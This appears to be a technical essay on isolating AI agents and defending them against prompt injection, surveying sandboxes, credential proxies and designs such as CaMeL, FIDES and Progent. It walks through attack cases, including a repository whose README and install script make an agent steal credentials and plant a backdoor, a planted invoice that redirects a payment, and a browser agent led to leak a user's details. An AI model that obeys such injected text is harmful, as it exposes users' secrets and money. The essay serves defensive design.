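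The software that enforces a mount has to handle symbolic links, which are file-system entries that point to another location. Suppose the agent may read a folder called `project`, which contains a link named `assets` to the folder holding the user's private SSH keys (used to log in to other machines). A check on the text of the path `project/assets/id_rsa` passes because the path starts in the permitted folder. The operating system then follows the link and opens the key. If the software resolves the link first, it checks the real location and refuses access. Seatbelt resolves links first. On a Mac, `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`, so a Seatbelt rule has to name `/private/tmp` to have any effect.

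Some files need protection even inside a writable folder. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to the agent's own settings and to git hooks, scripts that the version-control program git runs automatically. Anthropic explains that a sandboxed command could otherwise grant itself permissions or plant code that later runs outside the sandbox.

Sandboxes usually restrict network access by removing the direct connection and leaving a single channel to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards traffic. When a sandboxed program requests a host, such as a public library of software packages, the proxy checks the name against a list of approved domains. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes such allowlists as the common way to limit where an agent may connect. Programs that don't use the proxy, including most database clients, cannot connect at all. In Claude Code, the allowlist starts empty,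 and in the ordinary permission mode the user has to approve each new domain.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) points out that file limits and network limits depend on each other. Without a network limit, a hijacked agent could read the user's SSH keys and send them to an attacker. If the agent had a network limit but no file limit, it could alter a program that runs outside the sandbox and use that program's connection.

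Credentials can stay outside because the proxy can add them to requests on the agent's behalf. Claude Code's cloud version handles git this way:

1. The git program inside the sandbox sends its request with a limited credential that works only with the proxy.
2. The proxy verifies that credential and the contents of the request, for example that the agent is pushing code only to the branch the user configured.
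3. The proxy attaches the real access token and forwards the request to GitHub.

A local session can protect a token in a similar way by masking it. The sandboxed program sees a placeholder, and the proxy swaps in the real token on requests to hosts the user has named. This requires the proxy to decrypt the traffic, a feature Anthropic still labels experimental. In both cases, an attacker who controls the agent cannot copy the token and use it elsewhere, but can still use it through the proxy for any request the proxy accepts. The check in step 2 therefore matters as much as where the token is kept.

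### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic isolates its three main agent products differently, mostly because their users have different needs and differ in what they can judge.

The web product, claude.ai, runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers and discards the container's files after the session. The code never touches the user's computer, so the main task is to protect Anthropic's systems and isolate customers from one another. This design tightly limits the damage an attack can do, but it also rules out a lot of useful work because the container can't access files on the user's machine and keeps no workspace between sessions.

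Claude Code can work on a developer's computer because a coding agent is of limited use without the developer's files and tools. At launch it could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. The engineers thought this would work because developers can usually understand the commands they approve. But within weeks, users were paying less attention to the approval prompts. Anthropic then added a sandbox built on Seatbelt and bubblewrap. Commands in the sandbox can write to the project folder without approval and have no network access by default.

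The company reports that this sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. This is good evidence that sandboxing reduces interruptions, which may help users concentrate on the prompts that remain. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stops.

Anthropic's current documentation describes Claude Code's sandbox as "not a complete isolation boundary", although its 2025 announcement claimed that sandboxing leaves even a successful injection "fully isolated". The sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands, the kind a developer types into a terminal. The agent's built-in file and web tools run outside it under separate permission rules. So do hooks and local MCP servers (add-on programs that connect an agent to other tools). Sandboxed commands can also read most of the computer by default, including files that hold credentials. If a command fails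 in the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it outside, unless the user or an administrator has disabled that option. To put one boundary around everything, a developer can run the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's open-source sandbox software.

Cowork is for office workers, most of whom cannot be expected to judge whether a shell command is safe. Its first version therefore ran in a full virtual machine on the user's desktop, and the user did not have to approve commands. The virtual machine could access the agent's settings folder and a workspace folder the user chose. Credentials stayed in the host's keychain, where the operating system stores passwords.

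In this version of Cowork, the agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine. Claude Code has a process outside its sandbox that determines whether the limits apply to each command, and a clever injection or a tired user can cause it to make an exception. Cowork had no such process, so no component could exempt the agent from the limits.

But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host and left code execution in the virtual machine, so that Claude could still respond and help the user fix the problem. It also moved local MCP servers out, because they were hard to audit inside and some needed to reach programs on the host. The engineers say that moving the loop had minimal impact on security, since the virtual machine still limits the code the agent runs.

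That is true of code, but the loop also reads and writes files in connected folders and fetches web pages, which Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* lists among the tasks that moved to the host. There, a permission system in the application, rather than the hypervisor, enforces the limits. The engineers warn that custom components tend to be weaker than well-tested ones such as hypervisors, so the change seems to have weakened security more than they suggest.

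Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes a newer design in which sessions run in the cloud by default, with the loop and the code together in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers. The agent can request files from folders the user has connected through the desktop application, and its traffic passes through a proxy that the sandbox cannot reconfigure. This means Anthropic's servers process any local files the agent opens. Companies also lose some visibility because the security software on their computers cannot monitor a cloud session, although it could not monitor activity inside the local virtual machine either.

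### A hostile repository

Suppose a developer downloads a code repository from a stranger and asks a coding agent to install the project and run its tests. The README file, which explains the project, tells AI assistants to read the developer's cloud credentials and send them to a "compatibility service". The repository also has an install script, which starts when the agent installs the project. The script does the following:

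- searches the computer for SSH keys and access tokens;
- sends what it finds to the attacker's server;
- adds a line to the developer's shell start-up file, so that the attacker's program will run whenever the developer opens a terminal;
- tries to exploit a bug in the kernel;
- inserts a hidden back door into the project's source code.

Model training might stop the README's request, but it does nothing about the install script.

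Claude Code's local sandbox lets commands read credential files by default, so the script's search may well succeed unless the developer lists those files as forbidden. Tokens may also be in environment variables, settings that a program inherits from the one that started it. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes one open-source project's precautions, which include removing variables that look like credentials before the agent starts.

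The script cannot send what it finds directly to the attacker's server, because that server is not on the allowlist. Under the ordinary settings, the developer sees a request to approve an unfamiliar domain and has to refuse it. With a strict allowlist, the proxy blocks the connection without prompting the developer.

If the agent follows the README's request with shell commands, the same network limit applies. But the agent could instead read the credentials with its built-in file tool and send them with its web tool, and the shell sandbox covers neither tool. Only permission rules could stop it then, unless the developer has put the whole agent process inside the boundary.

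The file limits block the change to the shell start-up file, which lies outside the project folder. They would also block a git hook inside the project, because hooks are on the list of protected files.

If the kernel exploit works, the process sandbox fails, and so would an ordinary container. Under gVisor, the script would have to break gVisor's kernel first. In a virtual machine, the script would take over the guest kernel but find only the files the developer had mounted there, and it would still have to get past the hypervisor to reach the host.

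None of these boundaries prevents the back door, because the agent needs to write to the project folder to do its job. A read-only mount would prevent it, but the agent then couldn't fix anything. An overlay would at least let the developer inspect the changes before accepting them. If the developer misses the back door and releases the software, the back door will run on other people's machines, outside any sandbox the agent had.

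All of this assumes that the boundaries work as designed, which they have not always done.

### Actions on outside systems

Isolation protects the machine and the data on it, but many of an agent's most important actions take effect elsewhere. The design studio's email assistant could still pay the attacker if it ran in a microVM with a strict allowlist and a proxy held its bank credentials. The attacker's message would give a new account number for the printer, and the assistant would request a payment of £1,840 to that account. The proxy would attach the credential because the bank is an approved destination, and the payment would go through even though every part of the isolation had worked.

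The forwarded payroll email is similar. If the owner has given the assistant a tool for sending mail, the message leaves through the mail provider, which must be reachable for the tool to work. In Cowork's cloud sessions, Anthropic's servers make the calls to connected services such as a mail account, so that the access tokens can stay outside the sandbox. This protects the tokens, but it also means that the sandbox's limits do not apply to those calls.

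Tran and colleagues acknowledge in their proposal that fixed network rules can keep an agent away from an unapproved service but cannot stop it from sending too much data to an approved one. They would therefore add a second check, also outside the agent, based on what the data is, who will receive it and what the user asked for. The agent supplies part of the information about the task that this check needs, so an attacker who controls the agent may be able to get past the check.

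## The case for keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Neither the sandbox nor the protected bank credential recorded whose words led the studio's assistant to pay the new account. People who favour separation want the program around the model to record this, or to divide the work so that the component that chooses actions never reads the mailbox.

Narisetty and colleagues point out that programmers solved SQL injection by changing the structure of queries, after attempts to recognise hostile ones had failed. A parameterised query sets the command first and adds the user's text afterwards, in a slot whose contents the database never treats as a command. A model's context has no equivalent slot, so software outside the model has to provide one.

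Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, give a reason for this separation that applies even when nobody injects an instruction. They attacked a personal assistant whose prompt told it to check identity and consent, in a strict order, whenever someone requested private information. In one attack, an outsider shared a page that mixed real and invented facts about a person and asked the assistant to clean it up. The assistant revealed which facts were real by refusing to delete them. It never started the checks because it had not classed the job as a request for information. This attack and two similar ones leaked between 43.8% and 75.6% of the protected items, compared with 1.9–3.0% for the attacks that the checks had been developed against. If the model decides whether a check applies, an attacker who writes what the model reads can influence that decision.

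### Eleven attacks and the principles they violated

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (May 2026, since revised) is a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, three universities and elsewhere. It argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and enforce security outside the model.

The paper proposes three mechanisms. The first is a provable separation of instructions from data, similar to one that already exists for computer memory. An operating system can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, so text an attacker writes there cannot run as code. The authors would like an equivalent for a model's context, but they conjecture that persistent attackers will always get past a separation that the model itself performs. They therefore add a second mechanism, least-privilege sandboxing,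 with software that translates the user's request into a formal policy and verifies the translation. The third is information-flow control, because a sandbox controls only whether the agent may open a file, not where the contents go afterwards.

As evidence, the paper analyses eleven attacks that security researchers demonstrated on real products, and marks which of five security principles each violated. All eleven violated secure information flow, six violated least privilege, and three violated complete mediation. Two violated the rule that attackers must not be able to tamper with the security mechanism. Two exploited the weaknesses of the people who use or run the system.

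An attack on Operator, an OpenAI agent that controlled a web browser, shows why information flow matters. The user asked the agent to investigate an issue on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Text in the issue led the agent to an attacker's page, which sent it to the settings page of another site where the user was logged in. The agent copied the user's personal details there and pasted them into a text box on the attacker's page, which captured them immediately. A browsing agent must be able to open pages, copy and paste. To identify this sequence as theft, a monitor would have to trace the pasted text back to the user's account.

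The score of eleven out of eleven is weaker evidence than it looks. Ten of the cases come from one researcher's blog, Embrace the Red, which is also listed among the authors' affiliations. The category is also very broad, because an injection is itself untrusted text that flows into an action, so nearly any harmful injection counts as a violation. The table supports the diagnosis that these products did not control where data went, but it gives little idea of how many of the attacks a working system would have stopped. In discussing the Operator case, the paper says that building information-flow control for models remains an open problem.

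### One model that plans and one that reads

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a way to get some of this protection with ordinary models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools, and the developer assumes an attacker may take it over at any moment. A controller sits between them. It is an ordinary program that holds the untrusted text and refers to it by variable names. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the steps are as follows.

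1. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`.
2. The controller fetches the email but gives the privileged model only the name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
4. The controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the controller puts the summary on the screen.

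The privileged model never sees the email or the summary, since a summary could repeat the attacker's instructions. Willison allowed one exception for cases where the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, because the controller can verify that the answer is one of them before passing it to the privileged model.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and any mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The quarantined model could also write a message that persuades the user to paste private data into a hostile website.

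Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another flaw, which Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, said was new to him. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model can plan the right steps without opening the notes. But the quarantined model has to read them to find the address, and an instruction planted there can make it return the attacker's address instead. The controller then follows the plan and sends the document to the attacker. The pattern protects the choice of actions but not the values used in them. In the studio, it would stop the assistant from forwarding the payroll email but not from paying £1,840 to the wrong account.

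### CaMeL and the plan as a program

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") to close this gap. They describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, the 2025 paper Willison was discussing. CaMeL keeps the two models and replaces the controller with an interpreter, a program that runs other programs line by line.

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task, in a restricted version of the Python language.
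2. The interpreter runs the program. It attaches a tag to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it.
3. When a line computes a new value from old ones, the interpreter passes their tags on to it. An address that the quarantined model found in an email is as untrusted as the email.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy for that tool to the arguments and their tags. It then makes the call, refuses it, or asks the user.

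A policy can be very short. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a simplified one, a few lines of Python that let the agent create a calendar event if all the attendees are trusted. In Bob's case, the policy for sending mail would check whether the user already trusts the recipient's address. If not, the system would ask the user before sending anything.

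CaMeL calls the tags capabilities. Unlike Hardy's tokens, they do not grant the right to use an object. They still address the same confusion, because the interpreter can use them to tell whose data each argument contains.

The design can also protect privacy. Extracting an address from a message is easier than planning a task, so the quarantined model could be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that hosts the planning model would then never receive the mail.

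Users or their administrators have to write and maintain the policies, which the CaMeL paper lists as a limitation. Xiang and colleagues object to fixing the plan in advance. A program written before the agent has seen anything can fail on an ordinary surprise, such as a missing software package, and nobody who starts to debug a program knows which files the work will involve. Xiang and colleagues want agents to revise both the plan and the policy as they work. Because this lets untrusted results influence the plan again, they would have a model judge each proposed change from a short structured description, without giving it the raw text.

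Wen and colleagues take a middle course in AGENTSYS. Their main agent chooses each step based on the results so far, but separate worker agents read the raw content and return only values in a declared format. An attacker who controls the content can presumably still choose a value that fits the format.

### Rules for combining labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that makes the rules for tags precise. Each piece of data has a label $(I, S)$, where the integrity $I$ is $T$ for trusted data and $U$ for untrusted data, and $S$ is the set of people who may read the data.

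When a computation mixes two pieces of data, the result gets the label

$$(I_1, S_1) \sqcup (I_2, S_2) = (I_1 \sqcup I_2,\; S_1 \cap S_2),$$

where $I_1 \sqcup I_2$ is $T$ if both inputs are trusted and $U$ otherwise. One untrusted ingredient makes the whole result untrusted, and only people who may read every ingredient may read the result. Suppose the payroll email has the readers {owner, accountant} and the printer's invoice has {owner, printer}. A summary of both has only {owner}.

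Labels are also ordered by how restrictive they are. We write $(I_1, S_1) \sqsubseteq (I_2, S_2)$ if the first label is no more restrictive than the second, meaning that $S_2$ is contained in $S_1$ and that either $I_1$ is $T$ or $I_2$ is $U$.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, state the condition for allowing an action. Suppose the agent proposes to call a tool $f$ with arguments $a_1, \dots, a_n$. Let $\ell$ be the label of the context in which the model chose the call, and $\ell_i$ the label of argument $a_i$. A policy sets an upper limit $\pi_f$ for the choice and $\pi_i$ for each argument. The system allows the call if

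$$\ell \sqsubseteq \pi_f \quad \text{and} \quad \ell_i \sqsubseteq \pi_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

Kolluri and colleagues say that two policies are enough for most practical purposes:

- **Trusted action.** The model must have chosen the call in a trusted context, and every argument that the policy names must be trusted. This suits payments and deletions.
- **Permitted flow.** If the call sends data $d$ to a set of recipients $R$, then $R$ must be contained in $S_d$, the set of people who may read $d$.

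A tool may send data out if either the decision to send it comes from a trusted source or the recipients already have permission to read it. If the owner tells the assistant to send the payroll file to a new bookkeeper, the system treats the disclosure as intended. If untrusted text may have influenced the decision, the recipients must already have permission to read the file. This flow rule doesn't prevent hijacking by itself. An attacker could still make the assistant repeatedly send the payroll file to an accountant who is allowed to read it, but could not receive a copy.

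### The trouble with reading one stranger's email

A simple agent that follows these rules soon becomes useless. Anything in the model's context could affect its output, so the software has to give that output the combined label of everything the model has read. Once the model reads one outside email, its context stays untrusted, and the trusted-action policy blocks every payment for the rest of the session. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the general problem label explosion, because eventually every value carries every label.

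FIDES avoids much of this by hiding data, as Willison's controller does, but more selectively. It puts a tool result into a variable only if showing the result would make the context's label more restrictive, so the planning model can still read anything harmless. The planning model can open the variable, which makes the context untrusted and limits what the agent may do next. It can also query a quarantined model about the hidden data and fix the format of the answer, for example yes or no. FIDES records that format in the label, and a policy may let a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email influence an important action, since the attacker controls only one bit. This is reasonable for many questions, but if the question is whether to make a payment, controlling that bit is enough for an attacker to get the payment approved.

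Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls completes it whatever the data contain. Sending the top three emails to a colleague is data-independent because the planner can pass the messages along without reading them. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is data-dependent because the tools can't be chosen until the list has been read. CaMeL's fixed plan suits data-independent tasks. FIDES can also attempt data-dependent ones, though the agent may have to open the list and so lose permissions it needs to finish.

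Kolluri and colleagues address this problem by having the agent ask the user to endorse the data. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each needing an important action. Without endorsement, the agent has to ask for approval ten times after opening the email. If the user reads the email first and vouches for it, the system relabels it as trusted, and the agent can complete all ten items without asking again. This relies on the user reading carefully, because if an attacker has added an eleventh item and the user misses it, the endorsement covers that item too.

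Researchers are also trying to make the labels more precise. Costa and colleagues cite a method that finds which messages influenced a response and regenerates the response from those messages alone, so that it inherits fewer labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes another idea, which is to remove or alter an input and measure how much the agent's actions change.

All of these rules depend on correct labels at the start. Narisetty and colleagues describe assigning origins as the part that every such system has to trust, and note that the deployed form of FIDES treats data with no label as trusted.

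Secrecy labels also have the problem that a paraphrase or a hint can reveal a record without copying it. Shim and colleagues propose FlowSeal, a defence that intercepts every tool call that writes or shares data, regardless of how the agent's model assessed the request. FlowSeal still uses a language model to judge whether a proposed message would reveal a protected record, but this model receives only the records and the message, so the attacker's conversation cannot influence it directly.

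### How much to guarantee

FIDES's guarantee covers direct flows of data, but not what an observer can infer from which actions the agent takes. For example, if a lawyer's name appears in the outgoing mail only on days when the accounts look bad, an observer who sees the name can infer that the accounts look bad. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter property, noninterference, which also rules out such inferences. They rejected it because an agent that had read anything secret could then use almost no tools with visible effects.

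*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a different reason why noninterference is too strict. Alice tells her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. What a stranger receives then depends on her private data, which noninterference forbids even though Alice wants her calendar shared this way.

Dongol instead compares the agent with a hypothetical reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if it reveals nothing to an attacker that the reference agent would not also reveal. Suppose a stranger's email contains an instruction to send the calendar, and the assistant follows it. The attacker gains nothing, because a genuine meeting request would have produced the same reply. If the email also asks for the reset code and the assistant includes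 it, that is a leak, because no email could get the code from the reference agent.

Using this definition, Dongol proves, with a proof assistant that checks every step, that one simple rule makes any plan relatively secure. When the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor must revoke every tool that an injection could call, and it must never restore them. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call, that a schedule fixed in advance determines when the model obeys an injection, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

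Revoking a tool protects against injected instructions only if it happens early enough. Suppose an agent reads an untrusted email, then reads a secret, and then gives up the ability to send mail. An instruction in the email can make the agent send the secret before it loses that ability. If the agent gives up the ability between reading the email and reading the secret, the instruction can still make it send whatever it remembers from earlier sessions. Only revoking the ability before the agent opens the email prevents both leaks.

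An assistant under this rule cannot reply to a message it has just read. This is not a loss under Dongol's definition, because the reference agent has the same restriction. A monitor that blocked every call would pass the test perfectly. The proofs also don't cover injections that make an agent act without leaking anything. The studio's payment to a false account is mainly that kind of harm.

### Six patterns and what each gives up

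In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models, and ask what useful agents developers can build if they accept restrictions. Their rule is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six patterns that follow this rule to different degrees.

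| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a list of prepared actions and never sees their results | Any task that depends on what an action finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Changing course; an attacker can still alter the content of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which code or another model combines | Free-form findings, and comparisons that need several documents side by side |
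| Dual model | The planner handles untrusted text only by variable name | Plans that respond to what the text says |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Improvising when the program meets a surprise; content remains open to tampering |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt once it has served to choose an action | Replies that reflect the details of the request |

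The map-reduce pattern shows what a developer gains by keeping untrusted text away from decisions. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. With an ordinary agent, instructions hidden in one hostile file could make it send other documents to an attacker. Under map-reduce, an isolated model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. At worst, a hostile file is mistaken for an invoice and emailed to accounts, and an attacker could get a file there anyway by submitting a real invoice.

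The patterns that fix a plan in advance let an attacker do more. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a manager, text planted in a calendar entry can rewrite the schedule that the manager receives, though it cannot change the recipient or add another message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and CaMeL has it too when it processes the studio's invoice.

### The planted invoice under CaMeL

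The owner asks the assistant to summarise today's email and pay the printer's invoice. The planning model receives only this request and might write the following program, in which `reader` is the quarantined model.

```
emails  = get_emails(day="today")
summary = reader("Summarise these emails", emails)
invoice = reader("Find the printer's invoice", emails,
                 format={amount: number, account: text})
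pay(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
show_owner(summary)
```

The studio has set two policies:

```
pay:         allow if the account is on the supplier list,
             otherwise ask the owner
send_email:  allow if every recipient may read the body,
             otherwise ask the owner
```

With FIDES's notation for the labels, the values look like this.

| Value | Integrity | Readers |
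|---|---|---|
| Payroll email | U | owner, accountant |
| Printer's real invoice | U | owner, printer |
| Attacker's message | U | owner, attacker |
| `emails`, `summary`, `invoice` (from all thirty messages) | U | owner |

The attacker's instruction to forward the payroll email now fails because the program contains no line that sends mail, and the quarantined model that reads the instruction has no tools. The attacker can at most distort the summary.

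If the owner had also asked for a confirmation to be sent to the printer, the program would call `send_email`, and a hijacked reader could put salaries in the text. But if the reader wrote the text from all thirty messages, its label would allow only the owner to read it, so the interpreter would stop the call and ask. It would also stop a harmless confirmation written from the same messages, because the label records everything the reader might have used. A more careful program would write the confirmation from the owner's request alone.

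The new account number does not go unnoticed either. It came from an email and is not on the supplier list, so the interpreter asks the owner before paying. An owner who calls the printer will discover the fraud, but one may well approve the payment after reading in a summary, which the attacker helped to shape, that the printer has changed banks. The planner could avoid both the question and the attacker's number by taking the account from the supplier list, but then the money would go to the old account when the printer really does change banks.

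Now suppose the program does use the supplier list, and the planted message is a "corrected" invoice for £8,140. The account is right, the payment was in the plan, and the amount is a number, as the format requires. The amount is labelled untrusted, but so is the true figure of £1,840, because both come from invoices. Costa and colleagues' own version of the rule for important actions requires every argument to be trusted, which would block both payments. Kolluri and colleagues' version lets the studio leave the amount off the list of arguments that must be trusted, but then either payment would go through, and the planted invoice would make the studio overpay the printer by £6,300.

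An outsider gains nothing from the overpayment except the damage it does, but a dishonest supplier would profit, and so would anyone who could collect a refund from the printer. Neither model has to malfunction for this to happen. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that false data can corrupt a tool's arguments even when the agent follows no outside instruction. To stop the overpayment, the studio needs a rule about the amount itself, such as a cap on each payment or a requirement that the payment match the studio's order. Such a rule would work the same way whatever led the agent to pay.

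## The case for limiting what an agent may do

A cap on payments still holds when an attacker controls everything the model outputs. People who favour such limits argue that developers should not give certain combinations of powers to any single agent, however good its model or sandbox.

### Two rules about dangerous combinations

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. GitHub's official MCP server gave agents all three. An agent using it could read public issues, which anybody can file, so an attacker could use an issue to make the agent read the user's private repositories and open a pull request (a proposed change to code) that exposed their contents.

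Companies have usually fixed such holes in their own products by blocking the route by which data could leave, and OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT restricts features for the same reason. But no vendor can do this for a user who connects tools from several sources. Willison advises those users to avoid the combination entirely. He gives little weight to filters said to catch 95% of attacks, because he considers that rate a failing grade in web security.

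Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, it allows an agent no more than two of these properties in a session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state (for example by paying, editing or deleting) or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three in one session must work under supervision, for instance with a person approving its actions. Meta applies the rule to an assistant that reads and answers email. The developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, or keep it away from real data. The developer could also let it write only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft before it is sent.

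The two rules give different results for an assistant that reads outside mail and the studio's files and can delete those files, but cannot send anything out. An attacker cannot use it to steal data by Willison's trifecta test, but it needs supervision under Meta's Rule of Two because it has all three properties, since deleting a file changes state. Meta's rule is better here because a planted email could lead the assistant to wipe the client archive. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, agreed that the trifecta covers only data theft and that the Rule of Two fills that gap.

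Both rules allow an agent that reads strangers' messages and posts in public but holds no private data. The recruitment company's Twitter bot was roughly this kind of agent, and strangers still got it to threaten to overthrow the president. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes Meta's original diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "Safe". Willison soon added a note to *New prompt injection papers* saying that untrusted input and the power to change state can do harm without any private data, and that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. Meta's team accepted the point and revised the diagram. Meta presents its rule as a supplement to least privilege.

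An agent's capabilities may also change during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the web without access to internal systems, then loses outside communication when it gains that access. It cannot switch back, because its context still contains untrusted web content. For the same reason, it should presumably also lose the ability to change the internal systems.

### From tool lists to rules for websites

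The coarsest way to limit an agent is to give it a fixed list of tools, but a tool can allow much more than its name suggests. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from six national agencies led by the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, cites a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

Credentials can limit what an agent may do with a tool. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends creating a token for each task, tied to the person who requested the work and the program running the agent. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each valid for a specific resource and action. If the company using the agent suspects a compromise, it stops issuing credentials, ends the affected tasks and tells other systems to reject credentials already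 issued.

Even a credential with narrow permissions can leak if the agent writes its own web requests. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar points out that a hijacked agent could have a generic proxy add the credential to a request and send it to the attacker's server. He proposes sealed tools, where a separate program fixes the address and form of each request and the agent supplies only the parameters. Someone then has to define a tool for every service, and the agent can't explore unfamiliar ones.

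Restricting a browser agent's tools does little to limit it, because it can do almost anything on a site where the user is logged in just by clicking and typing. Google's Chrome browser therefore also restricts its agent by origin, which is roughly a website. For each task, "origin sets" specify which sites the agent may read and on which of those it may also click and type. The component that adds sites to these sets does not see web content. This would have hindered the theft in which OpenAI's Operator pasted a user's details into an attacker's page, because that page would first have had to be added to the sites where the agent could type.

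ceLLMate, a research sandbox for browser agents, makes finer distinctions by checking the requests that the browser sends. A click looks much the same whether it opens a page or deletes an account, but the resulting requests differ. With a map of what each request does on a given site, a rule can let an agent read past orders and forbid it to place new ones. Meta suggests another website-level limit for a travel assistant, which would open only addresses that trusted sources return and never one that the agent composed. An attacker could then no longer have it put private data into a web address.

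### Progent's rules for each task

Rules can be narrower still if they change with the task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a program between the agent and its tools to check every call against a list of rules. The check doesn't use a language model. Each rule allows or forbids a tool and may set conditions on the arguments, such as an exact value or a pattern. If no rule matches, Progent blocks the call and returns an error message so the agent can continue with the rest of the task.

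In simplified notation, a rule for the studio's payment might be:

```
allow pay
  when account = PRINTER_ACCOUNT    (from the supplier list)
  and  amount <= 2000
```

This rule blocks the payment to the attacker's account and the "corrected" invoice for £8,140. If the list has no rule for `send_email`, Progent also blocks the payroll email, even if nobody foresaw that attack. But a false invoice for £1,990 would pass if it used the printer's real account. The genuine payment could also go through three times, because the rule checks each call separately. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) deals with repetition by keeping a log of completed actions, so that a policy can require that an action has not already happened.

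In Progent, a model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice.

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. Alice's list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. The model proposes rules that allow reading mail, looking up the user's Slack name and posting there.
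3. The agent finds the Slack name, and the model proposes to allow posts to that name only.
4. One of the recent emails tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this fools the model, it proposes a rule that allows sending mail.

Before any change takes effect, an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, compares the proposal with the current policy. Write $C(P)$ for the set of calls that policy $P$ allows. Replacing $P$ with $P'$ is a narrowing if

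$$C(P') \subseteq C(P),$$

in other words if no call exists that $P'$ allows and $P$ does not. Progent applies narrowings automatically, such as the limit on Slack posts. Expansions, such as permission to send mail, need approval. An update that drops one permission and adds another has to count as an expansion as well, or an attacker could trade a harmless permission for a dangerous one.

Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that without approval, the set of calls open to the agent can only shrink. The approver may be a person, or a setting that grants or refuses every expansion. Refusing every expansion would stop Alice's list from working, and granting every one would make the solver pointless, so a person has to tell Alice's request from the attacker's, even though in both cases an email has led the model to ask for more permissions.

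Xiang and colleagues criticise Progent for showing raw tool results to the model that updates the policy, because an attacker can use those results to manipulate the model. The solver answers much of this criticism, because a fooled model can no longer add a permission by itself. In tests on AgentDojo, a common benchmark for agent security, only 6% of updates needed approval. But Xiang and colleagues count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that require a change of plan or policy, so ordinary work may well produce more approval requests. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent checks only tool calls, so an attacker can still make the agent mislead its user in text.

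### Who should write the rules

The studio owner's request mentioned neither an account number nor a limit of £2,000. Other requests are vaguer. If a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, someone has to define "urgent", and Xiang and colleagues argue that even a perfect model could not do this without the user. A program can enforce only definite rules, so somebody or something has to fill in what the request leaves out.

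An administrator can write rules once for everyone. No planted email can change these rules, and they can include facts that users rarely put in a request, such as the supplier list and the spending cap. But the administrator doesn't know in advance what each task will be, so a fixed rule will be too loose for some tasks or too strict for others. For example, the assistant needs `send_email` to update a client, but when it is summarizing the inbox, the tool only gives an attacker a way to send data out.

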